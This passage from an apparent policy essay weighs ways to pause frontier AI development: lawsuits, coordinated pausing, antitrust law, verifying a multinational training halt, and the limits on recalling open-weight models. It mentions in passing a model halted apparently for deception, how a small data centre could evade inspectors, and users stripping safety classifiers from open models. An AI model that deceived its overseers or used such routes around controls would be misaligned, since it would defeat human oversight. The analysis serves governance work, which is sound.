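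California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is narrower. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This resembles an ordinary negligence claim, so the state has a better chance of winning than the nonprofits do. But a victory would more likely lead to penalties or stricter testing at OpenAI than to a halt, and it would not bind OpenAI's rivals. No ruling has been reported in this case either.

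### Coordinated pausing

The developers could also stop together by agreement. Alaga and Schuett worked out a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), with five steps:

1. Developers, or outside auditors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
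3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety measures in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes coordinated pausing from a company cancelling its own model. When OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors kept going. Under coordinated pausing, they would have had to stop similar work too, provided that the tests covered deception as well as dangerous skills. OpenAI would then have had less reason to fear falling behind, and its competitors would have had to ask whether their own models had the same fault.

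Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In the third, they all submit their models to one auditor and agree to pause if any of the models fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

Anthropic carried on when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, which is a discouraging sign for voluntary pauses. A private agreement would put more pressure on other developers to pause, but it would also give them a reason to avoid finding problems, since one bad test result could stop the whole industry. Having an auditor choose and run the tests would make problems harder to avoid finding. Only a legal requirement would bind a developer that refused to sign the agreement.

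### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes the second and third versions risky. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell as illegal, even when the competitors have good intentions. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An agreement to delay new models would similarly limit what customers could buy.

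Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let AI companies hold safety talks. Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about some safety work, since companies can share test methods, publish their findings or stop on their own with little legal risk. But Amodei's concern is valid for a promise to stop if a rival stops, which is the kind of agreement that antitrust law targets.

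On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, citing the companies' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks weak, because executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed to one, and Anthropic's decision to carry on in August suggests that they hadn't. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages, so even a weak lawsuit may make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

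Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance could settle which conversations between companies are legally safe, but it would not fully protect an agreement to pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a voluntary agreement. It would be a fairly minor obstacle to a frontier pause that Congress imposed, because each company would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with its competitors.

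### Stopping in several countries at once

Such a law would still leave developers abroad free to continue. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading with export controls, although it can regulate AI better at home. The alternative is for several countries to stop together and check on one another.

How difficult that is depends on what they agree to stop. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public. Training and internal use happen inside data centres, and the same chips that train a new model also answer customers' questions about recipes. To verify a halt to training, governments would need:

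- a definition of the forbidden work, probably based on the amount of computing power;
- a record of who owns large numbers of advanced chips and where they are;
- inspectors or monitoring devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing trade secrets;
- a way to find sites that nobody has declared;
- an agreed response when someone cheats.

The fourth item may be the hardest. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold is about 10,000 H100 chips, which at 700 watts each would draw only 7 megawatts. Even with cooling and other equipment, that is a small data centre, and a government could probably hide one for a while. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a site ten times as big.

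The June order avoided all these problems because Anthropic ran both models through its own systems and those of a few cloud companies, and the government could check for itself whether the models were still available.

### Models that nobody can recall

No government could have done the same to a model whose weights were already public. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, so anyone can keep a copy on a portable hard drive.

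Safeguards don't solve the problem either. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the classifiers that satisfied officials in June would never work for open models, because users can remove them. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. A US order therefore could not have stopped attackers from using a model to produce that code.

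Governments can still make published models harder to use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the advanced chips needed to run a large model for many users, and the cloud companies that rent out those chips. Such controls would hinder a company serving a million customers more than a small group running one copy.

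Stopping publication in advance would be more effective, but Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models. If judges decided that publishing weights is a form of speech, the government would have to justify each refusal to allow publication under clear standards and give developers a prompt hearing. It would also have no power over publication in China. A frontier pause could keep more capable models from appearing, but people could still use the models they had already downloaded.
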